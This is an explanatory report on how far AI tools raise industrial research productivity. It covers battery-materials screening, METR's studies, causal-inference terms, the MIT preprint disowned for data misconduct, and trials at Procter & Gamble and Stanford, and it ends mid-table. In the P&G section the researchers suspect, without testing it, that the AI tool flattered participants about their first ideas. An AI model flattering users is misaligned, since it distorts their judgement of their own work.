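# How much AI tools raise the output of industrial research and design, and how far the estimates can be trusted

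## What a gain in research productivity means

Industrial research is the work that companies pay scientists, engineers and designers to do in the hope of new or better products, such as drugs, batteries, chips and software. Since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, many companies have given these people AI tools, and they often report that research now goes faster or yields more. The size of the gain is disputed. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, reports that experienced programmers in its early-2025 experiment took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI. A year later, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, and seven of them estimated on at least two questions that their work was ten or more times as valuable as it would have been without AI. The tools improved a good deal between the two studies, but the experiment also measured how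 long tasks took, while the survey measured how valuable people thought their work was.

### One battery material, from idea to prototype

A project by Microsoft and the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), a US government laboratory, went through most of the stages of industrial research. It began with the idea of using AI to find a new solid electrolyte. The electrolyte is the part of a battery that charged atoms, or ions, travel through between the two electrodes, and a solid one could be safer than the liquid in ordinary lithium batteries. According to Microsoft's *Discoveries in weeks, not years*, chemists normally start by reading published studies and guessing what might work, which is harder because scientists seldom publish their failures. At this stage there is little to count except the hours spent, the number of ideas and judges' ratings of them.

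The next step was design. Chen, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Accelerating computational materials discovery with artificial intelligence and cloud high-performance computing*, took known crystal structures from a database and swapped in other elements from a list of 54, which gave 32,598,079 candidate materials. In the simulation step, AI models estimated which candidates would be stable and kept 589,609. Further filters kept only materials that contain enough lithium, block electrons, survive a battery's voltages and let lithium ions move, which left 147. Filters for cost, softness and weight cut these to 23, of which 18 had compositions that nobody had reported before. The screening took about a thousand rented virtual computers less than 80 hours. The candidates are numerous and easy to count, but all of them are predictions.

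The team tried to make four materials. Three of the attempts instead produced a well-known form of a known compound. The fourth material, a chloride of sodium, lithium and yttrium, matched its predicted structure. Simulations had put its conductivity at 0.12 millisiemens per centimetre at room temperature, but the powder reached only about a fiftieth of that, even at 100 °C, where ions move more easily. At this stage an observer can count successful syntheses and measured properties, and the count has fallen from millions to one.

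The work produced two provisional patents, which are early filings that reserve a date and that no examiner has yet judged. PNNL also built working prototype batteries, largely by hand. Shannon Lee, a materials scientist there, ground the ingredients with a mortar and pestle, pressed them into a pellet and baked it. The process took ten hours or more, which she called relatively quick, since some materials take a week or two. In Science News' *Artificial intelligence helped scientists create a new type of battery*, an outside scientist said the nice thing about the paper was that it went "all the way from start to finish". But before a company could have a product and sales to count, Microsoft says, hundreds of batteries still had to be tested over thousands of charging cycles, and the chemistry might not work at larger scale.

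Most projects never succeed commercially. Stevens, Burley and Divine (1999), in *Creativity + Business Discipline Higher Profits Faster From New Product Development*, put the odds of commercial success for a substantially new product at 1 in 300 when someone submits the idea, and 1 in 125 once it is a small project with a patent. The odds improve to 1 in 9 after detailed analysis, 1 in 4 during major development and 1 in 1.7 at launch. For raw, undeveloped ideas, the Saskatchewan Research Council, drawing on the same underlying data, gives 1 in 3,000. These figures date from the 1990s and average over very different industries, so the exact numbers matter less than the steep rise in the odds between idea and launch. Because a small project with a patent still has less than a 1% chance of success, a patent count is a poor measure of how many products will follow. Similarly, a tool that doubles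 the number of ideas will not double the number of products unless the extra ideas are as good as the old ones and somebody has time to develop them.

### Why companies and economists care

Research productivity is useful research output per unit of research input, such as researcher hours or money. The best-known measurements come from Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*. They treat an idea as something that improves a technology by a fixed percentage, so they measure research output as a growth rate and divide it by the number of researchers the research budget could hire. Computer chips are their clearest case. The density of transistors on a chip has grown by about 35% a year since 1971, but the number of researchers needed to keep up that pace rose 18-fold. For the US economy as a whole, research effort rose 23-fold between the 1930s and the early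 2000s while research productivity fell 41-fold, halving about every 13 years. Among listed companies, it fell by roughly 10% a year. A company whose research productivity is falling has to keep expanding its research just to grow at the same rate, so a tool that raised each researcher's output would be very valuable to it.

Economists dispute what the decline means, although Clancy's review for the OECD, *Are ideas getting harder to find?*, found considerable consensus about what the data show. They disagree about what to count as output. *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) counted patents and found that US firms get more of them per unit of research spending than they used to, but that firms' growth has weakened once patents are taken into account. *The Rising Returns to R&D* (2025), a US Census Bureau working paper on manufacturing, also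 finds rising returns to research, but infers that new ideas make rivals' technologies obsolete sooner, so each gain lasts a shorter time. Bloom and colleagues acknowledge that their title might more accurately have asked whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve.

Castellacci, Ciarli and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research*, list at least five measures of research productivity in use and note that they do not move together. Papers, citations and scores on writing and coding tests rise with AI use, without a matching rise in novelty or breakthroughs.

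### Speed, output and value

A speed gain is how many times longer the same tasks would have taken without AI. Nathan Baker of Microsoft says that the AI models in the electrolyte project ran up to half a million times faster than the quantum-chemistry calculations they replaced. That gain applied to only one step and did not shorten the ten hours of grinding and baking.

An output gain is the factor by which a countable output, such as candidates, patents or lines of code, increases. At Anthropic, the maker of the AI model Claude, contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) points out that this does not mean they did eight times as much research, since coding is only part of the job.

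A value gain is how many times more valuable a researcher's total work is with AI than it would have been without it. This is the gain a company would most like to know and the hardest to measure. For the electrolyte, it depends on whether a battery containing it ever sells, and on whether the chemists would have found something as good without AI.

The same people can report a much larger gain in speed than in value. In METR's survey, the median speed gain was 3 times and the median value gain was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording of the question. METR's explanation is that people take on tasks because AI has made them quick. For example, a researcher might have AI build an interactive dashboard for her data, which would once have taken days and which her project hardly needs. METR (2026), a note on how workers shift between tasks, calls this a "Cadillac task" and shows that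 the speed gain is higher for the tasks people choose once they have AI than for the tasks they did before. A measure of speed can also fail to capture value when AI makes possible a worthwhile task that nobody would have attempted without it. Screening 32 million materials may be an example.

### What would have happened without the tool

The claim of "weeks, not years" depends on what would have happened to the same people or firms without the AI tool. Nobody can observe this counterfactual directly. Microsoft offers a comparison with an earlier PNNL battery project that took several years, but that project involved a different kind of battery and may have been a harder problem. A more useful comparison would be with a similar team looking for the same electrolyte without AI.

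A randomised experiment makes such a comparison by letting chance decide who, or which task, gets the tool. Suppose a chemist lists forty synthesis plans she has to write, and a coin toss marks each one "AI allowed" or "AI forbidden". Hard and easy plans then fall into both groups about equally, so if the average hours differ by more than chance would explain, the tool caused the difference. METR ran its programming experiments this way. Results vary with the setting. *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025), a review of evidence across many occupations, found gains of about 20–60% in controlled experiments and 15–30% in experiments during people's ordinary work. More than 70% of the experiments used simple, well-defined tasks, unlike much of the work in research.

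When economists can't assign a tool at random, they compare how output changes over time for users and non-users. For example, laboratory A buys an AI tool and goes from 20 new materials a year to 30, while laboratory B doesn't buy it and goes from 20 to 26. Economists would attribute four of A's ten additional materials to the tool, assuming that A would otherwise have grown as B did.

If laboratory A also installed a robotic furnace that year, the assumption fails. The furnace is a confound, which is something other than the AI tool that differs between the compared groups and could explain the result. Choosing a laboratory B with the same equipment helps, but researchers can only match laboratories on confounds they have thought of.

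A selection effect distorts an estimate when the people, tasks or firms studied are not typical of those the estimate is about. If a laboratory offers its tool to volunteers and the quickest chemists step forward, the tool will look better than it is. Selection can also make an estimate too low. In METR's second experiment, which began in August 2025, 30–50% of the programmers said they had withheld some tasks from the study because they did not want to do them without AI. The tasks on which AI would have helped most were therefore the most likely to be missing, and METR thinks its estimate is probably too low.

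A confidence interval is the range of effect sizes reasonably compatible with the data. A laboratory that tries a tool on a thousand samples will get a much narrower interval than one that tries it on ten. Programmers who returned for METR's second experiment took 18% less time on tasks with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. So a substantial speed-up is the better guess, but a small slowdown is still possible. The interval accounts only for chance variation, not for the tasks that people held back.

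Two more terms that come up often are "standard deviation" and "self-report". Quality has no natural unit, so studies give effects on it in standard deviations, which measure how much scores spread. If judges' scores for synthesis plans average 60 with a standard deviation of 10, a gain of half a standard deviation is five points. A self-report is a user's own estimate of the gain from a tool. A chemist who says that AI saves her a day a week is guessing how long her work would have taken without it, and she may be honestly mistaken.

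### Kinds of AI, and kinds of help

Specialised models, each built for one scientific job, screened the electrolytes. The team trained the main one on 317,489 snapshots of crystal structures to predict energies and forces between atoms. Language models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini read and write almost any sort of text or code, so they can do jobs it cannot, such as drafting a patent application. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) examined 15 million interactions with Gemini and more than 2,600 specialised models. They found that scientists use language models for coding, general analysis and manuscripts, and specialised models for predictions and data in their own field.

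An agent is a language model that uses software tools to carry out a task of many steps by itself. For the electrolyte problem, an agent might write the screening code, run the simulations, read the results and decide what to simulate next. The 2024 project did not use agents. *Breaking Bottlenecks in Solid Electrolyte Discovery with Large Artificial Intelligence Models* (2026) describes it as closer to a sequence of filters followed by laboratory checks than to an autonomous loop in which each experiment guides the next search. Agents have since improved a lot, at least in software, where according to METR they can finish some projects that would take a person days or weeks.

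AI was assisting the chemists when the models ranked the candidates and the chemists chose four, made them and measured them. It would have replaced the researchers on that project if an agent had chosen the materials, directed a robot to make them and written up the measurements without a chemist stepping in. AI can also replace a researcher on a single task. If a chemist corrects an AI-written synthesis plan, AI has assisted her, but if the lab uses the plan unchanged, AI has replaced her on that task.

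### Which stages the evidence covers

None of the usual kinds of evidence covers a project from idea to sale.

| Kind of evidence | Stage of the project | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised experiments on product ideas and research drafts | Idea | Judges' ratings, hours |
| Randomised experiments on software and AI research | Design and simulation, where the work is mostly code | Hours per task, test scores |
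| Self-reports and logs of AI use | Any stage, but mainly desk work | Hours saved, value as the user sees it |
| Records of AI discovery systems | Design, simulation and experiment, sometimes prototype | Candidates, successful syntheses and tests |
| Comparisons across firms, patents and papers | Patent and product | Patents, publications, sales |
| Anthropic's AI research, seen from inside | Design and experiment, both in software | Code merged, staff estimates |

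One study claimed to cover most of the chain at once, from new materials through patents to prototypes, in a single company's laboratory. It became the best-known study of the subject, but MIT disavowed it in 2025.

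## The materials-science study that MIT disowned

In November 2024 Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a second-year PhD student in economics at MIT, released *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* as a preprint, a paper that no journal has yet reviewed. He claimed that an AI tool had raised the discovery of new materials at a large American company by 44%. Six months later MIT said it had no confidence in the data and asked for the paper to be withdrawn. Nobody can rely on any of the paper's figures, including those repeated below. They still matter because they shaped what many economists, journalists and officials believed about AI and research, and because some pages that repeat them have never been corrected.

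### The experiment as Toner-Rodgers described it

According to the preprint, the company had 1,018 scientists in 221 teams working on materials discovery. It supposedly gave them an AI tool in three waves about six months apart, starting in May 2022, and randomly chose which teams went first. The waves contained 404, 419 and 195 scientists. Teams still waiting for the tool were the comparison group for teams that already had it.

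A scientist would enter the properties she wanted, such as a certain refractive index, and the tool would propose compounds likely to have them. Toner-Rodgers described it as a set of graph neural networks, which represent a material as a network of atoms and bonds. The tool used a technique called diffusion, adding noise to a known structure and then removing the noise to produce a new structure. It also learned from the laboratory's tests of its earlier suggestions.

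Toner-Rodgers counted a material as discovered once it entered the company's internal database of compounds fit for use in products. He also counted patent filings based on the new materials and prototypes that contained them. He claimed that by the last five months of the study, the tool had raised discoveries by 44%, patent filings by 39% and prototypes by 17%. The figure closest to research productivity, which hardly anyone quoted, was prototypes per dollar. By his estimate, it rose by only 13–15% after allowing for the costs of the tool, the additional testing and the scientists' larger bonuses.

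The claimed gains were very unequal. The least productive third of the scientists got little out of the tool, while the output of the top tenth rose by 81%. To explain this, Toner-Rodgers divided the work into thinking up candidate materials, judging which ones to test, and testing them. He claimed that AI had automated 57% of the idea-generation tasks, and that the share of scientists' hours spent on ideas fell from 39% to under 16% while the share spent on judging rose from 23% to 40%. In a survey with 447 responses, 82% of the scientists supposedly said they were less satisfied with their work, mostly because it used less of their skill.

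He fitted these claims into a simple model of search. A laboratory ranks its candidates from most to least promising and tests them in that order, until another test costs more than it is likely to bring in. The expected number of discoveries is the sum of the tested candidates' chances of success. Suppose two candidates out of ten are good. A chemist with perfect judgement finds both in two tests, while a chemist who picks at random needs about seven on average. An AI tool can therefore help by putting more good candidates on the list, and hurt if its suggestions are harder to rank than the chemist's own. Toner-Rodgers claimed that both things happened, and that the quarter of scientists with the weakest judgement ranked the AI's suggestions no better than chance. The model is sensible, and he took it from earlier work by other economists. But the size of the effects has to be estimated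 from data, and the only data he had were supposedly from the company.

### Why economists believed it

The study's dataset appeared to track the effects of a randomly assigned AI tool from ideas to prototypes, whereas other kinds of evidence each cover only a stage or two of research.

The paper's details were plausible too. Discoveries and patent filings rose five or six months after the tool arrived, and prototypes rose after more than a year, about the order one would expect. The gain was smaller for prototypes than for materials, as it would be if prototyping were a bottleneck. Toner-Rodgers also addressed the objections an economist would raise, reporting that the new materials were no worse than the old ones, that the company had not spent more per material on the teams with AI, and that teams were not racing each other to the same discoveries. He listed caveats as well, including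 that none of the products had reached customers.

Two of MIT's most prominent economists, David Autor and the Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu, had championed the paper, according to *An MIT Student Awed Top Economists With His AI Study*, an investigation for The Wall Street Journal (Dugan and Lahart, 2025). Autor thinks AI could narrow income gaps by letting more people do expert work, but in the preprint the best scientists pulled further ahead. Acemoglu doubts that AI will make workers much more productive, and the preprint contradicted that too. The results were probably easier to trust because a student who wanted only to please his mentors would hardly have picked them.

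Toner-Rodgers told the Journal in 2024 that an old classmate who worked at a large materials company had mentioned an AI experiment there, and that getting the data had been a "nightmarish process". He had spent two years at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, and nobody has challenged the research he did there. In November 2024 he presented the paper at a seminar of the National Bureau of Economic Research, the main organisation for American academic economists, and the audience received it well.

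### The warning signs

Most of these signs are much easier to see in hindsight, and several would mean little on their own.

The company was hard to identify. Very few American firms could have a thousand scientists devoted to discovering materials, and this firm's were supposedly spread across metals and alloys (32%), biomaterials (25%), polymers (24%) and ceramics and glasses (19%). In *AI, Materials, and Fraud, Oh My!* (2025), a blogger with a background in materials science could think of only four candidates, 3M, DuPont, Dow and Corning, and thought none fitted well. The blogger also asked why a company would run such an elaborate trial on its own staff and hand the results to a first-year PhD student instead of publishing them. Oddly, Toner-Rodgers referred in the preprint to "the inorganic compounds in my setting", although by his own count about a quarter of the scientists worked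 on polymers, which are mostly organic.

Almost everything he measured came out well, whereas large trials with this many outcomes normally find a few that don't change or that change in the wrong direction. Discoveries, patents and prototypes all increased. The materials were of higher quality, and the materials, patents and products were more novel. Scientists' accounts of how they spent their time matched their activity logs. In the final month, which he left out of the main analysis, the company reorganised its teams in a way that supported his theory. Almost 10% of the scientists with the weakest judgement lost their jobs or moved to others, against less than 2% of the rest.

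The study's measure of quality should have worried anyone who makes materials. For each new compound, Toner-Rodgers took the properties its designers were aiming for, measured how far the result fell from each target, and combined the distances into a single score. He then compared scores across metals, polymers, glasses and biomaterials. *AI, Materials, and Fraud, Oh My!* explains the problems with this method. Designers seldom aim for one exact value, and some properties vary by factors of thousands, so they would dominate a combined score. Companies often want a material to be durable, cheap and easy to make, and laboratories rarely record those qualities as simple numbers. For example, the Microsoft and PNNL electrolyte conducted far worse than predicted but still led to prototype batteries, so it is not obvious what single score it should get.

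His measure of novelty had a similar defect. He compared the atomic structure of each new crystal with more than 150,000 known materials and gave it one similarity score. According to the blogger, that calculation is hard even for specialists, and a score for an alloy isn't comparable to one for a very different kind of material. The blogger also noticed that the spread of scores looked "eerily similar" to a graph in a paper on new drugs that Toner-Rodgers had cited.

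The date was another reason for doubt. The company supposedly had the tool running across its laboratory in May 2022, half a year before ChatGPT was released, and working on everything from alloys to biomaterials. Toner-Rodgers himself wrote that even the best such models often propose unstable materials, and that the laboratory's output per scientist had fallen despite several earlier computational tools. A company can be ahead of published research, but it would usually want its customers and investors to know. By the preprint's averages, the scientists were finding as many as 570 new materials a year, and no company had announced anything like that.

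Dugan and Lahart obtained a draft from April 2024 in which the scientists worked in 421 teams, but the September draft had 221. The share of ideas generated by AI also fell, from "more than three-quarters" in April to 57% in September. Researchers often revise estimates as they clean their data, so the change in AI's share could be innocent. The change in the number of teams is harder to explain, because the company was supposed to have drawn lots among teams and would have needed a list of them before it began. When the Journal asked Autor whether he had seen the April draft, he said that he couldn't comment but that "these are legitimate questions".

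Some of the arithmetic in the preprint is also wrong. Economists mark an estimate with stars according to how unlikely it is to be due to chance, which depends on how large the estimate is compared with its standard error, a measure of its uncertainty. Toner-Rodgers gave three stars, the highest mark, to an effect on quality that was only twice its standard error and should have had two. He gave another effect, eleven times its standard error, two stars instead of three.

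The table on skill has a more serious problem. It gives the tool's effect as 0.0015 for a scientist of average ability, and an additional 0.148 for someone one standard deviation better at judging candidates. If these are materials per month, better judgement added almost 1.8 materials a year, in a laboratory where the average scientist had been finding fewer than half a material a year. If they are proportions, which is how the text treats the second number, the average scientist gained 0.15%. Neither reading fits a 44% gain. Honest papers contain mistakes too, so these don't show that anyone invented data, but a careful reader could have found problems without knowing any chemistry.

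### How the paper came apart

The first known challenge came from Charles Elkan, a computer scientist at the University of California, San Diego, who had led machine-learning teams at Amazon. According to Dugan and Lahart, he thought the tool sounded implausibly good for its date. The only American materials companies he knew of with so many scientists were 3M and Corning, and he wondered why either would keep so many discoveries secret. On 5 January 2025 he emailed Acemoglu and Autor with questions about the paper's "academic integrity", and they began to investigate.

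On 31 January Corning filed a complaint over the web address corningresearch.com with the World Intellectual Property Organization, a United Nations agency that rules on such disputes. According to the Journal, the agency found in its written decision that Toner-Rodgers had apparently registered the address. He never responded to the complaint, and Corning won control of the address. Whoever holds such an address can send emails that seem to come from the company. There is no public evidence of what, if anything, he used it for.

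Acemoglu and Autor took the matter to MIT's Committee on Discipline in February. Toner-Rodgers continued to promote the paper, presenting it on 5 March at an online workshop of the Materials Research Society. On 16 May MIT published *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025), which said that the university had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data". Privacy law and its own policy prevented MIT from disclosing the committee's findings, but the statement refers to "misconduct" and says that the author is no longer at the university. Acemoglu and Autor added that nobody should rely on the paper's findings in academic or public discussion. MIT had told Toner-Rodgers to withdraw the paper from arXiv, the repository that hosted it, but he had not done so. MIT then asked arXiv to withdraw it, and arXiv did.

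Toner-Rodgers gave a different account in a WhatsApp message to other students that May. He said that the data were real and came from a large materials company, but that when the company wanted to pull out, he faked the agreement that allowed him to use the data. He called this "a huge and embarrassing act of dishonesty" and said he should have abandoned the paper. He did not reply to the Journal's calls and messages.

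Corning and 3M both told the Journal that they had not run the experiment or shared data with him. Dugan and Lahart conclude that he appears to have invented the whole study, and the blogger thinks so too. No other company has come forward as the source of the data, though the denials don't rule one out. A forged agreement would also not explain why 200 teams disappeared between drafts. Even on his own account, the company withdrew its consent and nobody else can check the data, so the figures would be unusable. The episode doesn't show that AI tools do little for materials scientists. An honest trial might have found a gain of 44% or no gain, and the preprint gives no reason to expect one more than the other.

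### Who relied on the figures

The preprint spread quickly. A witness cited it in testimony to Congress the month it came out, and Nature covered it a few weeks later. According to Stanford's online list *Instances of Scientific Misconduct*, The Economist cited it too. The Decoder's *AI-supported research discovers 44% more new materials than conventional teams*, a typical report in the technology press, described it as a "large, controlled study".

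MIT was already investigating the preprint when the Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress, summarised it in a short brief published on 27 March 2025, *Case Studies of How Generative Artificial Intelligence is Changing Work* (2025). The brief also covered two other studies, of programmers and of customer-service agents, in which AI helped the less experienced workers most. The preprint reported that the best scientists gained most, and the brief attributed the difference to the kinds of AI tools involved.

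Five days later Christine Lagarde, president of the European Central Bank, gave a speech on AI and the European economy, *The transformative power of AI* (Lagarde, 2025). She cited the preprint as evidence that high performers benefit most from AI in complex work, and warned that inequality among workers would probably rise. She cited two other studies for the same point, one on running a business and one on investing, so her argument didn't depend entirely on the preprint.

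The researchers in Washington and Lagarde's staff could not have known of MIT's doubts. Elkan had raised his questions in January and the disciplinary committee had the case by February, but the public learned nothing until the middle of May. A university has good reasons to keep an investigation of a student confidential, but in this case it meant that people went on citing the paper for three months after its two best-known supporters had stopped trusting it. Acemoglu and Autor said they spoke out because the paper was affecting "discussions and projections about the effects of AI on science". One of the forecasts that drew on it, from the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, made a case for human-level AI by 2030.

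The Congressional Research Service corrected its brief as soon as MIT disowned the preprint. The version dated 16 May drops the preprint and quotes MIT's statement that nobody should rely on it. The correction also changed the brief's overall picture of who benefits most from AI. Across the original three studies, it was sometimes the weaker workers and sometimes the stronger ones, but in both remaining studies it was the less experienced.

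Other pages remained uncorrected. In July 2026 the European Central Bank's website still carried Lagarde's speech with the citation, and in August 2026 The Decoder's article still opened with the 44% and 39% figures as findings. These old pages don't show that economists still believe the paper, but a reader who finds one can't tell from the page that anything is wrong.

### Which checks would have caught it

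The simplest check would have been to ask the company. A supervisor or journal editor could have insisted on knowing its name in confidence, then phoned its head of research through the company's switchboard. Emailing a contact supplied by the author would not have been enough, because anyone who controls a convincing web address can reply. The call would also have exposed a forged data agreement, so it would have worked whether the data were invented, as the Journal concluded, or real, as Toner-Rodgers maintains.

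Patent records offered another way to check the study. The preprint's averages imply that the company filed up to about 160 applications a year, and patent offices publish most applications 18 months after the first filing. Many of the applications filed after the tool arrived should therefore have been public by late 2024. Anyone who knew the company's name could have counted them and compared the total with the paper's.

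According to the Journal, economists at MIT have discussed looking at the raw data behind students' papers. This would help, because inventing a large set of consistent records is much harder than inventing a table of results, and Toner-Rodgers claimed to have 1.6 million entries from the scientists' activity logs. But finding that the records are consistent wouldn't show where they came from. Rerunning the analysis wouldn't either, because it can reproduce a paper's results even when the data are invented.

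Peer review might not have stopped the paper. He had submitted it to the Quarterly Journal of Economics, a leading economics journal, and according to *AI, Materials, and Fraud, Oh My!* his website said that the journal had invited him to revise and resubmit it. The blogger suspects that it would have been accepted if it had attracted less attention, because the least believable parts were about materials and the referees would have been economists. Referees normally take it on trust that the data exist. They might well have caught the misplaced stars, but referees usually ask the author to fix such errors, which would have made the paper more convincing.

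A materials scientist among the referees would have had a better chance of spotting the problems, especially with the quality score, as would a supervisor who compared the April and September drafts. The problems came to light because someone who knew roughly how many companies could have run the experiment asked a question. Acemoglu told the Journal that economists will now become "more paranoid".

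Research inside companies will not be easy to check, because firms often share their records only on condition that nobody names them. A rule against anonymous data would exclude a good deal of honest evidence. But a company can stay anonymous to readers while an editor, or a second researcher with access to the same records, knows its name. In this case, Toner-Rodgers was the paper's only author, and no one at the supposed company vouched for the paper in public.

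## Randomised experiments on product ideas and research drafts

### A day of product ideas at Procter & Gamble

In 2024 Procter & Gamble (P&G), a large American maker of household goods such as nappies, razors and toothpaste, randomly assigned an AI tool to some of its staff. The company, which employs about 7,000 people in research and development (R&D), agreed to be named in the study. *The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues, 2025) first reported the experiment as a working paper, and the journal Organization Science published the final version in 2026. The researchers, four of whom worked at P&G, registered their plan before collecting any data.

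The analysis covers 791 employees, who each spent a day in an online workshop. They were randomly assigned to work alone or in a two-person team, with or without AI. Each team paired someone from R&D with someone from the commercial side, as P&G normally does at this stage. The AI tool ran on GPT-4, an OpenAI language model. Each person or team wrote down five ideas, picked one and developed it into a proposal.

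The problems came from the participants' own business units. One was how to persuade people who had never used a type of product to try it, and another was how to make it easier to choose from a range of products. Participants could propose a new product, packaging, advertising or a shop display. So the experiment covers the earliest stage of product development, and some of it is closer to marketing than to laboratory work.

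Twenty-two raters scored the 550 proposals from 1 to 10 without knowing which group each came from, and each proposal received about three ratings. The raters were business and engineering students or recent graduates, not P&G managers, though Dell'Acqua and colleagues call them experts. Their scores agreed only weakly, with a correlation of about 0.2, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none. This disagreement makes a real difference between groups harder to detect, but it doesn't favour either group.

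| Group | Quality, in standard deviations above people alone without AI | Average length in words | Share of proposals in the top 10% | Time spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no AI | 0 | 381 | 5.8% | Baseline |
| Team, no AI | 0.24 | 412 | 9.5% | About the same |
| Alone, with AI | 0.37 | 886 | 7.7% | 16.4% less |
| Team, with AI | 0.39 | 925 | 15.0% | 12.7% less |

A gain of 0.37 standard deviations is about 10% on the raters' scale. With a gain of that size, a randomly chosen proposal by someone with AI would score higher than one by someone without it about 60% of the time. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.17 to 0.58, so AI very probably helped people working alone, but the effect could be quite small or fairly large.

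Only the working paper reports time savings, and they are small in minutes because the typical person working alone without AI spent only about 25 minutes on the task. A second estimate, which gives less weight to the slowest participants, produces savings of 31% and 27%. Individuals using AI therefore worked between 1.2 and 1.4 times as fast as those without it.

P&G normally gives this kind of work to pairs, so the relevant comparison for a team with AI is a team without it. Teams with AI scored only 0.15 standard deviations higher on quality. If AI made no difference to teams, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 24% of the time (p = 0.24). The confidence interval runs from about −0.10 to 0.39, so AI may have done nothing for teams or helped them as much as it helped individuals. The clearer gain is in labour, since one person with AI did about as well as two without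 it.

The same caution applies to the best proposals. Teams with AI were almost three times as likely as individuals without it to produce a proposal in the top tenth, which *The Cybernetic Teammate* calls "breakthrough solutions". But the difference between teams with and without AI could easily be chance (p = 0.19), and a proposal needed high marks from only about three raters to count as a breakthrough.

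### Better ideas, but not better choices

Everyone in the workshop had to write exactly five ideas, even though AI can generate hundreds. This let the researchers separate the quality of the ideas from people's skill in choosing among them. The average idea was better with AI, and the gap between the best and worst of the five was the same as without it. AI did not make people better at choosing. Teams without AI picked the highest-rated of their five ideas about half the time, compared with roughly 37% for individuals and teams with AI. A random pick would succeed 20% of the time.

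The ideas that AI users picked were still better on average, because the users had better ones to choose from. The researchers suspect that the tool flattered people about their first ideas, or that people are worse at judging ideas they did not come up with themselves, but did not test either explanation. Toner-Rodgers had claimed that judgement becomes more important once AI supplies the candidates, and the P&G result is a small piece of usable evidence for that claim.

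AI also changed the kind of proposal people wrote. R&D staff working alone without AI leaned towards technical solutions and commercial staff towards market-oriented ones, but this difference disappeared when they used AI, and the raters scored technical and commercial proposals about equally. Among people working alone, those who seldom work on new products gained 0.32 standard deviations from AI and those who do so regularly gained 0.43, but this difference could easily be due to chance.

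One possible drawback is that proposals written with AI resembled one another more than those written without it. Many participants took more than three quarters of their final text from the AI's output. A company that collects hundreds of proposals to develop the best few may lose something if the proposals are too similar, though the researchers leave that question open.

### Other explanations for the P&G result

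The groups with AI also got an extra hour of training in how to use it on consumer goods, with a sheet of recommended prompts. Some of the prompts took users through standard methods of generating and refining ideas, which might help a person even without AI. The researchers reply that only 38% of the people with AI used the recommended prompts, and they did no better than the others with AI, so the prompts are unlikely to explain the gain. But people chose whether to use the prompts, and those who didn't had still attended the training. Giving everyone an hour of training on idea generation would have settled whether the training explained the gain. The groups without AI did take the AI training afterwards and repeat the task, but a second attempt mixes the effect of AI with that of practice, so the researchers left it out of their main results.

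Participants volunteered for the workshop through a company programme for learning about AI. The researchers then assigned them to groups at random, so their enthusiasm can't by itself explain the difference between the groups, but less interested colleagues might gain less. People who came to learn about AI and didn't get to use it may also have been disappointed and tried less hard. To reduce this risk, the researchers told everyone that they would get a personalised version of the workshop, did not mention the other groups, and rewarded the best proposals within each group separately. They think their estimate may be too low, because most participants had little experience with prompting. GPT-4 is also far weaker than the models of late 2026.

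Length is a more serious worry, because proposals written with AI were more than twice as long, and a tired rater might mistake a long, fluent proposal for a good one. *The Cybernetic Teammate* reports that longer proposals did not get higher ratings among people without AI, and that adjusting for typing errors hardly changed the results. The first finding is weaker evidence than it seems, because proposals without AI averaged about 400 words and so reveal little about how raters respond to 900. Stronger evidence is that the five initial ideas produced with AI were already better before anyone had developed one into a full proposal. The raters also gave proposals written with AI higher marks for novelty, impact and business potential but not for feasibility, which should also have risen if they were only responding to polish.

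The researchers did not observe any products. They say the best ideas were good enough to enter P&G's development process, but not how many there were or how many came from people with AI. They argue that even a slightly better chance of a hit could be worth hundreds of millions of dollars to a company of P&G's size. They may be right, but they are assuming that the proposals these raters preferred are more likely to become hits. P&G also has an interest in the study. It gave money to an institute at Harvard Business School, where several of the researchers work, and had earlier paid one of them as a consultant.

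### Do highly rated ideas survive being carried out?

Two Stanford experiments tested whether good ratings predict good results, but for AI research instead of household goods. For the first, *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), Si, Yang and Hashimoto paid 49 researchers in natural language processing (the study of how computers handle text) to write one research idea each. They also built an agent on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 language model, that looked up related papers and generated ideas on the same topics. All the ideas were for better ways to instruct language models.

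The experiment controlled for writing style more thoroughly than P&G's did. A language model rewrote every idea in the same style, and in a small test experts could tell AI ideas from human ones only half the time, no better than guessing. The AI ideas were still about 30% longer. Seventy-nine researchers, reviewing the ideas without knowing their source, gave the AI ideas 5.64 out of 10 for novelty and the human ideas 4.84, a difference too large to be chance. The AI ideas scored slightly lower on feasibility and slightly higher on overall quality, but chance could explain both differences.

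The human ideas were not the researchers' best. Most of the writers came up with their idea for the study, and on average they placed it at about the top 43% of their own past ideas. The reviewers also often disagreed. Si and colleagues compared the verdicts of one half of the reviewers with those of the other half and found that they matched 56% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and reviewers of finished conference papers agree 66–72% of the time. Reviewers' overall scores correlated closely with how exciting they found an idea and hardly at all with how feasible they thought it was.

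The agent's ideas lacked variety, as happened at P&G. It generated 4,000 ideas on each topic, but only about 200 were distinct, so running it for longer mostly produced repeats. *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* scored ideas one at a time, which can't show how similar they are to each other. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) compares the spread of AI ideas with the spread of ideas in papers by people.

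For the second experiment, reported in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 43 researchers to carry out the ideas. Each researcher chose some topics and was then randomly assigned an idea. In total, 24 received AI ideas and 19 received human ones. They each spent about 100 hours running the experiments and writing a short paper. A new group of 58 reviewers scored the results, again without knowing where the ideas came from.

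| Average score out of 10 | AI ideas, before and after | Human ideas, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.8, then 4.7 | 4.9, then 4.9 |
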